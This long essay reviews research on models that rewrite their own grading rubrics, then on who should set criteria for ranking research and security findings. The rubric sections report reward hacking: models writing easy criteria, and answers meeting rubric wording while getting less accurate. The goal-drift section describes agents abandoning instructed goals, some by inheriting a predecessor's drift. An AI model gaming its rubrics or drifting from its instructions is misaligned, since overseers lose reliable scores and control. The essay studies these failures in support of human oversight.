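### EvoRubric, step by step

In *EvoRubric* (2026), Guan, Hu and colleagues have a model revise its criteria throughout training. For each question:

1. The model writes eight answers.
2. The same model reads those answers, the original rubric and any criteria saved from earlier visits to the question, then proposes four sets of new criteria.
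3. A frozen copy of the model, taken before this training began, discards criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant.
4. A different frozen model grades the eight answers on the remaining criteria.
5. Each proposed set earns a reward for containing valid criteria, for separating the answers, and for scoring them much as the other sets do.
6. The set that agrees best with the others adds its criteria to a store, which holds at most ten per question. Saturated criteria leave the store, and so do the oldest ones when it is full.
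7. Each answer earns a reward for meeting the original rubric and the newer criteria, and training updates the model in both roles.

The original rubric, the validity checker and the grader stay fixed. Averaged over five tests of medical, scientific and creative writing, the smaller of two models scored 56.28, compared with 53.19 for the best alternative trained on the same data. The larger one scored 61.13, compared with 59.07. Letting the criteria evolve helped even when experts had written the original rubric, raising the score on one medical test from 41.83 with the rubric fixed to 44.64.

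The validity checker was essential. Three annotators examined the final criteria for 20 medical questions and judged 8 of 157 invalid (5.1%). When Guan and colleagues removed the checker, 75 of 192 were invalid (39.1%), many because they conflicted with medical facts. The model trained without the checker still beat fixed model-written rubrics on one medical test, by 43.13 to 38.89. On the other it scored 47.81, below its score of 49.25 before training. A developer who ran only the first test would have thought the new criteria were sound.

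The reward for agreement is the weakest part of the design. All four sets come from the same model, so they can agree because they share a bias, which is how sharpening goes wrong. Guan and colleagues accept that consensus doesn't establish correctness. The checker is independent of later training, but it has whatever blind spots the model started with. The share of criteria that were both valid and distinct also fell from 89% after the first pass through the data to 75% after the fourth.

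### Replacing only saturated criteria

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows much less to change. Its model writes eight video scripts for each request, and a criterion can be replaced only if all eight get full marks on it. If all eight score badly on a criterion, it stays, because it may describe something the model still has to learn. Another model compares the eight scripts and writes up to three replacements, and a judge scores the same scripts on them. Every other criterion keeps its wording and its scores.

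In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user had requested, so the model replaced that criterion with one for whether the plot explained its clues. A script that described its ghost as a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained went from full marks to zero.

| | EvoRubric | RARE |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | Permanent | Replaceable once every output gets full marks |
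| Later criteria | Removed when saturated, or when the store is full | Replaced only when saturated |
| Weight of a replacement | Set anew | Same maximum score as the criterion it replaces |

Scripts from the best version of RARE scored 75.80 out of 100, a gain of 3.82 points over fixed rubrics. In that version, the replacement criteria described flaws to avoid; describing qualities to aim for instead gained only 1.98 points. The model that wrote the replacements also scored the final scripts, which could have inflated the gain, but people preferred the RARE script in 38 of 60 pairs and the other in 13. Tian and colleagues also adapted two rival methods of revising rubrics for the comparison, and both did slightly worse than fixed rubrics.

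About 78% of the replacement rounds restored some difference between previously tied scripts. Of the 846 new criteria tracked into the second pass through the data, 24.5% had become saturated again.

A criterion's failure to separate outputs is a poor reason to drop it from triage, though separating outputs is a reasonable aim in training. If reviewers can reproduce the flaw in every security report this month, a reproducibility criterion doesn't affect the ranking. But if the model drops that criterion, next month's reports of imaginary flaws won't be ranked lower when reviewers can't reproduce them. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the retired requirements, but they checked only two passes. A triage team could avoid the risk by keeping such criteria as pass-or-fail conditions.

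### How rubrics go wrong

A model rewarded for meeting its own criteria can take a shortcut by writing easy ones. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a rubric before each answer and reward it partly for following that rubric. To block the shortcut, they add a reward that is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. Without this added reward, the average number of criteria on one set of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of experts' criteria that the answers met fell from 50.12% to 45.62%. The shorter rubrics mostly combined several requirements into one criterion. Rewarding the number of criteria prevents that, but a model could still write ten trivial ones.

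Yu and colleagues trained one version of the model only on its own rubrics. It followed instructions slightly better than a version trained on reference rubrics, but when another model used its rubrics to judge answers, accuracy was 68.13%, down from 71.74% before this stage of training. The rubrics had become better guides for the model's own writing but worse criteria for judging anything else. This result is more worrying for triage, because triage needs criteria for judging.

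Outputs can also meet the wording of a rubric but miss its purpose. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with fixed rubrics and a strong grader. Three leading models then compared its answers with those from before training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

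This probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights. Their judges were also models, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Still, nobody had rewritten these rubrics, so keeping criteria fixed doesn't protect against this failure.

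A stronger judge helps only partly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family rescore the outputs every 20 training steps, and treats a large gap between the two judges' scores as a warning. This can reveal a lenient judge, but two judges that apply the same rubric will both miss whatever it omits. Adding up the scores creates another problem, because an answer that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Similarly, an unanswerable question can still do well under CHNRI.

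Omissions are easier to find if someone looks for them deliberately. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues have one model attack a rubric by writing a bad answer that gets full marks. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to fix it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. One rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checks that the answer doesn't misplace Paris.

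The rubrics' accuracy at identifying the better of two answers rose from 70.11% before the attacks to 77.09% afterwards, 3.12 points above the best rival method. Yang and colleagues give the average number of criteria for only one set of tests, where it grew from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the gain probably came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy reached only 71.69% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer that anyone could check. The method depends on the second model's judgement, and that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

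The search also looks only for bad answers that score well. A triage team should worry at least as much about important findings that score badly, such as a slow harm with no victims yet. The team could also ask the attacker for a finding that clearly deserves attention but would rank last.

### Goals that shift during long runs

An agent can also drift without anyone rewriting its criteria. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market and then pressured them to pursue another. All the agents they tested drifted further from their instructions in long runs.

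Newer models resist drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise profit, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions. Over 30 rounds, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, drifted noticeably. But when other models took over from GPT-4o-mini and could read its record, several continued its drift, and some recognised the right goal without returning to it. Across all the stock-market tests, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Stronger models have come out since, but a triage system that replaces its model halfway through a backlog would still be wise to hand over the written criteria without the old model's record of decisions.

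In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents build video games from a written specification in much longer runs, averaging about 1,000 model calls. Bai and colleagues conclude from the development logs that the agents rarely lost track of the goal, even though the best of the four systems scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games met the specification. Poor results therefore don't necessarily mean that the goal has shifted. But nobody was pushing these agents towards another goal, and a game's specification is more definite than "find the most important flaws".

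Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room. They told agents to treat insured patients first, while messages from administrators and the deaths of critical patients pushed the agents to treat the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of patient pairs that an agent put in the wrong order according to the instructions. An agent that ignored insurance and treated the sickest first would score high on drift, but most doctors would say it had improved. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no standard criterion for telling such drift from acceptable adaptation.

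### A re-scoring test

A triage team should keep every version of its criteria and rescore a fixed set of old findings whenever the criteria change, so that every change is at least visible. Anyone who proposes a revision, whether a person or a model, should explain each large move in the ranking.

Suppose the old criteria ranked five findings A, B, C, D, E, and the new ones rank them A, C, D, E, B. Five findings make ten pairs. B used to come before C, D and E and now comes after them, so three pairs have reversed and seven haven't. Kendall's rank correlation is

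(pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) ÷ all pairs = (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

It would be 1 if nothing had moved and −1 if the whole order had reversed.

The correlation of 0.4 shows that the ranking changed a good deal, but it can't show whether the new ranking is better, because it would be the same whether B fell for a good reason or a bad one. If B is a flaw like the one in Temporal Server and fell because the new criteria include what access an attacker already needs, the change is an improvement. But B might instead be a serious flaw in software that only small clinics use, and it might have fallen because the new criteria include the number of users.

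The correlation can also stay high when one finding moves a long way in a long list. If the second of 200 findings falls to last place, 198 of 19,900 pairs reverse and the correlation is still 0.98. The team therefore needs a reason for each large move, and for any move across the cut-off for getting attention. The reason should cite a finding that the old criteria ranked wrongly and explain the mistake. A model can produce plausible general reasons for almost any revision. Yang and colleagues found weaker results when defects were only described, which suggests that general reasons are worth much less than a concrete case.

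To make the result easier to interpret, the team should first score the old findings twice under the old criteria, because an inconsistent judge will reverse some pairs even when the criteria haven't changed. It should also use the same judge for both versions, as EvoRubric does, and compare each new version with the first one as well as the one before it. If each of ten revisions has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous version, each reverses 2.5% of pairs. Together they could reverse 25%, which would lower the correlation with the first version to 0.5.

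A fixed set of findings can also miss changes in the criteria. The participants in the tweet study added criteria because they saw new kinds of mistake, and a criterion written for a new kind of finding may not change the ranking of the old ones. The team would then see a correlation of 1 and conclude that nothing had changed, so it should also score a sample of recent findings under both versions. It should hide the fixed set from any model that rewrites the criteria, since the model could otherwise learn to preserve the ranking of that set while changing how other findings are ranked.

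Reviewers checking whether a revision is an improvement only have to compare the pairs whose order it reversed. In the example, they would compare B with C, D and E without knowing which version of the criteria ranked which item higher. They can check the outcomes where those are known. Otherwise, they may still disagree about whether B matters more than C even when they agree on every fact about both. More scoring won't settle that disagreement, so whoever has the authority to approve changes to the criteria will have to choose.

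## Who has a claim to set the criteria

Suppose a model rewrites its criteria, and a flaw in software that only small clinics use drops to the bottom of the list. Several groups have some claim to decide whether the new criteria stand. Security researchers have one because they know best how the flaw works, though the people who know most about a finding are rarely the ones most exposed to it. The clinics' patients have one because they will suffer if an attacker uses the flaw. So do the government or company that pays for the checking and the developer that trained the model.

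### Researchers

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) makes the classic case for leaving the choice to researchers. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, compared science to a huge jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, hardly any will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group achieves no more than that person could alone. The helpers finish fastest by working in sight of each other and looking for the next piece they can place, so that the most competent person takes each step.

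No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields. Polanyi thought these overlaps connect the fields, so that astronomers and doctors apply much the same standards. These are plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, importance for theory and the interest of the subject) and originality, but not how much good a discovery would do. Polanyi called trying to steer science towards public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical", because nobody can tell where a discovery will lead.

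In January 1945, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded that summer. The people building the bomb could have answered at once, which weakens the example. Polanyi's stronger point is that Einstein couldn't have foreseen the bomb forty years earlier. That is a good reason to let physicists choose their own problems in basic physics. It applies less to a flaw in a program that hospitals already run, and Polanyi explicitly excludes research in industrial and government laboratories from his argument.

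Polanyi also cites a failed attempt to steer research. In 1945 the committee that distributed government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. After a year the Society singled out seven recommendations, and the universities took almost no notice. Polanyi concluded that a central authority can do little better than back the most distinguished scientists, whatever their subject. But no university had to act on the list, so the episode is weak evidence about advice that comes with money.

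Polanyi's jigsaw argument is a problem for anyone who wants scientists to hand triage to a model, because it depends on many people judging independently. If most laboratories let the same few models rank their findings, those models come close to being the single authority that Polanyi thought would bring science to a standstill, even if scientists wrote the criteria.

### Affected people and the public

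The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that science looks for truths that matter, and that what matters depends on people's needs and interests. He calls science "well-ordered" when its research agenda matches what a group of ideal deliberators would choose. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) describes these deliberators as together representing every perspective in the human population, including those of "people yet unborn". Scientists have taught them what each line of research might achieve, and they care about each other's wishes as well as their own.

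*Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Kitcher's ideal meeting for setting a research agenda. The deliberators decide which problems they want to address and how much weight to give each one. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success, an arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the deliberators vote on them. Kitcher doesn't intend anyone to hold this meeting, and he rejects an ordinary majority vote on research because most voters know little about it. He would accept any institution that reaches the result the ideal meeting would reach.

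Larroulet Philippi objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's ideal deliberators would decide. Kitcher suggests, for example, that they would fund research on each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how tractable it is. But they might prefer to favour the worst-off patients or to put equal effort into every disease, and nothing in the description of the deliberators rules out either choice. There isn't even a common measure for comparing fields as different as education and cosmology.

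Kitcher defends his ideal by arguing that reformers without one are only guessing, but people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would look like. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, suggests using the imaginary meeting as a warning instead. If the deliberators would clearly reject an agenda, something has probably gone wrong. For example, critics of medical research say that only 10% of its resources go to the diseases that cause 90% of the world's ill health, and it is hard to imagine a meeting that included the world's poor agreeing to that.

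### What patients and clinicians ask for

The James Lind Alliance, the British scheme in which patients and clinicians choose research questions, has now run more than 200 consultations, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. For each condition, a partnership asks patients, carers and clinicians what they would like research to answer. Its staff merge similar questions and remove any that an up-to-date review of the evidence has already answered. A public vote then cuts the list to 30 or fewer. At a final workshop, small groups rank the remaining questions and the organisers combine the rankings. The groups change members and rank again, for up to three rounds, before the whole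 workshop agrees on a top ten.

Crowe and colleagues identified the 126 treatments mentioned in the lists from the first 14 partnerships, which covered conditions from asthma to pressure ulcers. They compared these with the treatments in random samples of trials that recruited in Britain and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The table uses the corrected figures they published later that year.

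| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, social care, diet and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drug companies naturally test drugs, but even in trials with no commercial sponsor (the middle column), drugs were twice as common as in the priorities of patients and clinicians. Some of the gap may come from the method, since a trial registry misses research that takes other forms, and the last row includes priorities that named no particular treatment. Drug trials are also easier to design than trials of, say, a new way of organising care. But researchers had overlooked some questions. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group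 of respiratory researchers, said they would never have identified the enthusiasm for breathing exercises without the asthma partnership. A funder then paid for a trial.

A newer study, *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, matched British research grants to the Alliance's list for childhood cancer and found none that fell outside it. But the top priority was the main aim of 289 studies, while the next two most studied priorities had 63 and 36. The top priority is more effective and kinder treatments, which describes most research on treating cancer, so a project could easily match the list without anyone having consulted it.

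Patients and professionals can also disagree within one consultation. In *Identifying research priorities for pituitary adenoma surgery*, 155 people each picked ten priorities from a list of 33. The top ten among patients, carers and charities shared three priorities with the top ten among professionals. Two lists of ten drawn at random would also share about three (10 × 10 ÷ 33), so one group's top ten was hardly any help in predicting the other's.

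Health professionals sometimes disagree with both patients and researchers. *Determining the Research Priorities for Adult Primary Brain Tumours* reports how people in Australia and New Zealand ranked their top ten priorities, with higher averages meaning higher priority. Trials that include outcomes reported by patients averaged 4.8 among researchers, 3.5 among patients and other consumers, and 1.3 among health professionals. The groups were small, with 17 to 42 people in each, but a panel of health professionals would have ranked these trials much lower than a panel of patients or researchers.

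### Funders and governments

Keren argues that people with a right to their own money may, within limits, spend it on whatever research they like, and that no vote, real or imaginary, should override them. This is a good defence of a donor who wants to fund research on a rare disease. A government has a different claim because it spends other people's money and has to answer to them. Polanyi quotes with disapproval a 1946 memorandum in which the heads of British universities accepted that the government had "not only the right, but the duty" to make sure universities covered every field the nation needed.

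An earlier study that Crowe and colleagues describe supports the governments. It compared British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and medical charities mostly waited for researchers to propose trials, and these were mainly about drugs, cancer and heart disease. Health departments mostly chose the questions first and then invited proposals. Their trials covered many more types of treatment and a much wider range of illnesses. This comparison suggests that people can shape applied research, although Polanyi thought they could only kill or mutilate science.

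People who pay for research may not want to know what other people need to know. *Randomised trials in context* gives the example of exercise for depression. There is some evidence that exercise works about as well as drugs, but nobody can patent it, and few trials have tested it.

Governments don't have that motive, but voters choose them for their policies on tax or schools and hardly ever for their research agenda. Voters would also find that agenda hard to check. According to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*, large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States don't appear to report how much of their research addresses patients' priorities. Defenders of governments can fairly reply that a minister who ignores patients may lose office, while voters can't remove a panel of specialists or a software company.

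### Developers

Developers already influence the criteria, whether or not they have a right to, because they write the documents that describe how their models should behave. The two best-known of these documents limit how far a model may choose its own goals. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec restricted models to pursuing the goals that their instructions entail. The October 2026 revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

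Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks its Claude models to respect people's right to make their own decisions and not to undermine human oversight. If the people and companies that Claude works for disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. The constitution attributes this to Anthropic's legal and social responsibility for the model rather than to any special wisdom on the company's part.

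Responsibility for a model is a reasonable basis for deciding whether it is safe to use, but a weaker one for deciding which findings matter. If a user asks for "the most important flaws" without defining "important", the model relies on what it learned in training, and millions of users may get the same answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists the concentration of scientific power among the dangers of automating research.

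Developers can argue that somebody has to choose the defaults and that customers can replace them with their own criteria. A hospital can do this, but its patients usually can't, because they aren't the customers, and they may not know that a model ranked anything.

### People who cannot take part

Young children and people with advanced dementia can't join a consultation and need others to speak for them. Future generations can't join one either, nor can they complain afterwards. Their claim is strongest for slow harms such as B, the earlier example, because many of the people who would benefit from finding it haven't been born. Polanyi quotes Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and "those who are to be born", though Burke was defending tradition, not planning research.

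People who speak for those who are absent may put their own interests first. *Comparing international dementia research priorities* sorted 147 priorities from ten studies. Caregivers were the largest theme, with 37 priorities, while prevention had two. Caregiving is a serious problem, and there may be good reasons to think prevention is less tractable. But the people who would gain most from prevention don't have dementia yet, so they are unlikely to think of themselves as affected when a survey arrives.

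A representative of future people doesn't need to know everything they will want, and can safely assume that they would rather not have lead in their blood. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A triage panel could give one member a similar job. That member would be more useful in arguing about discount rates and cut-offs, where the interests of future people are fairly clear, than in guessing what those people will find interesting.

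### Dividing authority between stakeholders and researchers

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) combine several of these claims. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still apply as models improve. They hold that science should still give people a lasting, shared understanding of the world, in the service of human ends. A store of correct answers that nobody can explain would not provide that understanding.

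Stakeholders, meaning human institutions and the communities that research affects, have authority over its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. Neither kind of authority should pass to AI. Heidari and Mohseni admit that the boundary is blurred, because how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. They say the two groups sometimes have to decide together. Setting the cut-off for checking a suspected flaw would be one such decision.

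Heidari and Mohseni propose a test for delegating scientific work. People may give a task to AI if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so. Judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean have to stay with accountable humans. An AI can therefore propose questions, but a named researcher has to take responsibility for each one, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the AI's suggestion. They rely on colleagues to ask for those reasons, rather than on a ban on simply taking the top item on a model's list, because nobody could tell whether a researcher had done that.

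One proposal is to rank findings by how soon researchers should try to understand them. A "verified" finding has passed accepted checks, while people can also explain and challenge an "understood" one. Once trials have verified a treatment, doctors may use it before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. Researchers should try to understand a finding sooner if a mistake in it would do expensive or lasting damage, if much other work relies on it, or if it affects what people decide to pursue. If the stakes are exceptional, stakeholders may decide democratically and openly to skip understanding to save time, but people still choose the goals.

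Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for this. Understanding is valuable in itself, people need it to catch mistakes, and a society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue. If researchers could verify that an AI shared human aims, the second reason would be somewhat weaker, but the other two would not.

The word "stakeholders" is the weak point, because it covers funders, governments and patients, and the evidence from Britain suggests that they would choose different research. The division settles what researchers and AI may not decide, but leaves it much less clear who prevails when a charity wants to test drugs and its patients want to test exercise.

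### Would a perfect AI know our values?

Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that an AI that understood human values perfectly should choose the questions, since scientists and funders mostly choose them now without asking the people affected. They welcome AI that collects preferences and proposes agendas, but reply that values aren't fixed facts waiting for someone to discover them. Communities partly form their values by deliberating. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, they say, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. (Heidari discloses that Claude drafted the wording of this analogy from points that Heidari supplied.)

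The analogy holds for elections. People who lose an election accept the result partly because they took part and can try again, and nobody could confirm the AI's prediction without holding the vote. But the analogy assumes that the AI would be replacing an election. *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research* reports that researchers have mostly set the priorities for health research. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients involved in design of fewer than one-fifth of published trials* describes a 2025 analysis of 360 trial reports, of which only 18% included any involvement of patients or the public. If an AI that accurately represented patients replaced a panel of specialists, no patient would lose a vote.

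Heidari and Mohseni answer that poor practice is a reason to include more people in deliberation, not to replace it. Broader deliberation works for a national research budget, but people can't deliberate over each of the more than 31,000 unreviewed candidates in Anthropic's scan. Heidari and Mohseni accept that AI can make many routine choices under standards set by people, so the remaining disagreement is about who sets those standards.

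They also cite Kitcher for the view that deliberation settles what is significant. But on Larroulet Philippi's reading, Kitcher's standard for the research agenda is what an ideal deliberation would conclude, and nobody has to hold one. An AI that could accurately predict that conclusion would remove the main objection to Kitcher's ideal without violating the ideal. Keren supports their case better. Taking part in decisions may make people better citizens and lets them govern themselves, and an imagined vote does neither. But Keren also doubts that equality requires giving everyone an equal say over science.

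The best case for letting models choose is that they could represent more patients. A workshop has room for a few dozen people who are well enough to travel, speak the language and can take a day off, and it has time for about 30 findings. A model could read what many thousands of patients have written, in almost any language, and apply their concerns to every finding on a long list. Researchers could also test a model's accuracy by having it predict a new partnership's top ten before the workshop meets, then comparing its errors with those of specialists making the same prediction. If the model did much better than the specialists who now decide alone, patients would have good reason to prefer it.

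Khosrowi raises two doubts about letting models judge which discoveries are significant. The practical doubt is that models may be bad at inferring values, especially new ones, because much research doesn't state the values behind it. King similarly says that people are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable, but is describing current systems, which are improving quickly. The doubt in principle is that, on some views, a discovery is significant only because people played the right part in deciding that it is, so a model's choice could never be enough. Khosrowi doesn't take a side on this principle, but anyone who finds it convincing should probably object to most existing panels too.

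A natural compromise is for people to state their values and for the model to rank findings accordingly. Khosrowi sees four problems with it:

- People often discover their values during the research. Many questions about fair algorithms, for instance, came up only as work on machine learning advanced.
- A model's recommendations may carry other values from its training data that nobody can see.
- Researchers in a hurry to publish have an incentive to accept the ranking without thinking about its values.
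- Most existing systems for predicting discoveries have no way to take stated values into account.

Developers can fix the last problem, and models that score findings against a written rubric largely avoid it. The first problem is harder and resembles the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed, in which people worked out what they wanted by looking at outputs. A model that perfectly predicted people's present values could still miss the values they would form after seeing its ranking.

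An AI might also have a claim of its own. Heidari and Mohseni point out that current systems have no reputation at stake in what they assert and that nobody can sanction them as members of a profession. They add that communities decide whom to hold responsible and have changed their minds before. If an AI could one day answer for what it asserts, Heidari and Mohseni would let the wider community decide how to share direction with it.

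### Three groups, three rankings

Even with exact data on everyone's preferences, an AI might not be able to determine what the group wants. Suppose patients, researchers and funders have equal votes on three findings.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | A | B | C |
| Researchers | B | C | A |
| Funders | C | A | B |

Patients and funders rank finding A above B, so A beats B by two to one. Patients and researchers rank B above C, so B beats C. Researchers and funders rank C above A, so C beats A. Whichever finding comes first, two of the three groups prefer the same alternative. Each group is consistent and honest, and the cycle arises only from combining their rankings. Kitcher's ideal deliberators could face the same problem, since they also finish with a vote.

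The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If every possible ranking were equally common, a large electorate would have a cycle over three options about 9% of the time. Cycles are more likely when there are more options and less likely when voters share opinions.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever those rankings are. The rule can't meet all of these conditions:

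- If everyone puts X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where they put anything else.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Practical voting rules usually don't satisfy the second condition. The Borda count, a common one, gives each finding 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. In the example above, all three findings tie at 3 points. In other cases it produces a clear order that depends on what else is on the list. Suppose three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. But if the organisers drop C as a near-duplicate of another question, A beats B by three votes to two, even though everyone ranked C below B. Any workshop that adds up ranks runs this risk, and the people who merge the questions beforehand may never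 know they changed the winner.

Arrow's result applies to rankings, and scores can avoid it because they also show how strongly people feel. Suppose the same three groups score the findings out of 10.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Researchers | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Funders | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 12 |

B now wins clearly. But the total makes sense only if a patient's 8 means as much as a funder's 8, and nobody has a way to check that. (A similar question arises with QALYs about whose valuations supply the weights.) Scoring also rewards exaggeration. If the funders raise A to 9 and lower B to 0, keeping their ranking the same, A wins by 19 to 18, which they prefer to a win for B.

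Deliberation helps in a different way, by changing people's preferences before they vote. Cycles can't occur if all the voters see the options as lying along one line and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. A group choosing between deadlines of 30, 60 and 90 days probably thinks this way. The political theorist Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that organised discussion moved people's rankings somewhat closer to this pattern. Discussion can therefore make a majority decision more coherent, even when people still disagree about the best option. It is less likely to produce this pattern when the options are as different as a vaccine, a software flaw and a theorem.

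Consultation can still be useful despite these problems. If every group ranks a finding last, it goes last. But in the middle of the list, the voting rule, the scale and the choice of options can all affect the order, so whoever picks them has some of the authority over the ranking.

### Asking the public how models should behave

Developers have begun to consult the public about the documents that set out how their models should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked alternative answers to contentious requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec and found that participants mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, the company adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. The survey let the public influence the document, but OpenAI wrote the questions and decided which disagreements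 to act on.

In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on rules proposed by the public. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers kept statements that had support across the main opinion groups and left out those that divided the groups, including statements on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

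That is a sensible way to write general rules of conduct, because a model can often work without a rule on a divisive subject. A triage team can't leave out disputed questions so easily. Even if people disagree about whether many small harms outweigh one disaster, the team still has to rank a finding about one above a finding about the other.

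## How authority over the criteria can be divided and checked

Whether many small harms outweigh one disaster is among the questions that the philosopher Norman Daniels listed in 1994 as unsolved problems of rationing. People can agree on every general principle of fairness and still answer it differently. A few years later, Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin suggested that such people could at least agree on a fair way to decide. They were writing about American health insurers, which refuse treatments to patients who had no part in writing the rules. They called their proposal "accountability for reasonableness", and it has four conditions:

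- Decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people, who want rules they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant.
- People can challenge a decision, and decision-makers revise it when new evidence or arguments turn up.
- Somebody with the power to do so makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

The relevance condition would bar a triage team from prioritizing flaws in a company's products because the company is a good customer. But it doesn't determine how to weigh relevant reasons against each other, such as how many people a flaw affects and whether it could kill someone.

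### What happened when health services tried it

NICE, which has cited the framework in its own guidance, publishes its reasoning and lets companies and patient groups appeal against its recommendations. A research project that began in 2006 introduced the four conditions in one district in each of Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia. Maluka and colleagues reported in 2011 that managers in the Tanzanian district became more open about their decisions, but that weak public participation and tight budgets limited the effect. In Canadian hospitals, Gibson, Martin and Singer found that powerful participants could dominate a process whose rules looked fair. In 2005 they proposed a fifth condition, that organisers work to reduce such differences in power.

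Most of these studies record what participants thought of the process. Few of them could show that the decisions themselves got better.

Critics object that a fair procedure can still give an unfair result. John Rawls contrasted lotteries with criminal trials. Any outcome of a fair lottery is fair, because there is no other standard to judge it by. A trial is supposed to convict the guilty, but even a properly run one sometimes convicts an innocent person. If triage is like a trial, a panel could publish its rule of ranking flaws by number of users, hear every appeal against it, and still leave the patients of small clinics exposed. The philosopher Gabriele Badano argued in 2018 that the framework leaves conflicts between values to intuition, which lets custom and vested interests decide them.

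The objection is correct, but no better procedure follows from it. People who disagree about which ranking is fair can't use that ranking to test a procedure. The four conditions make a bad result easier to find and reverse, as happened with Oregon's dental caps. A panel can also add a few fixed limits, such as a rule that no finding with a credible risk of death waits more than a month, whatever its score.

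### Who does which step

Ranking discoveries involves several steps, and one group doesn't need authority over all of them. The table shows one workable division.

| Step | Who decides | What a model can do | Check on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose criteria | Anyone | Propose its own | Every proposal cites a finding that the present criteria rank wrongly |
| Approve weights and time horizon | A panel that includes people at risk | Show how each option changes the ranking | Anyone can repeat the calculation |
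| Score findings | Named staff who answer for the ranking | Score nearly everything | Known answers and random review |
| Change the rules | The same panel, on fixed dates | Draft the change | A re-scoring test before the change takes effect |
| Hear appeals | People who neither set the weights nor scored | Assemble the record | The person appealing can correct it |

Letting a model propose criteria is low-risk because a proposal changes nothing until people approve it. A model saves the most time in scoring, but its mistakes are also hardest to see there, so most of the checking should focus on scoring.

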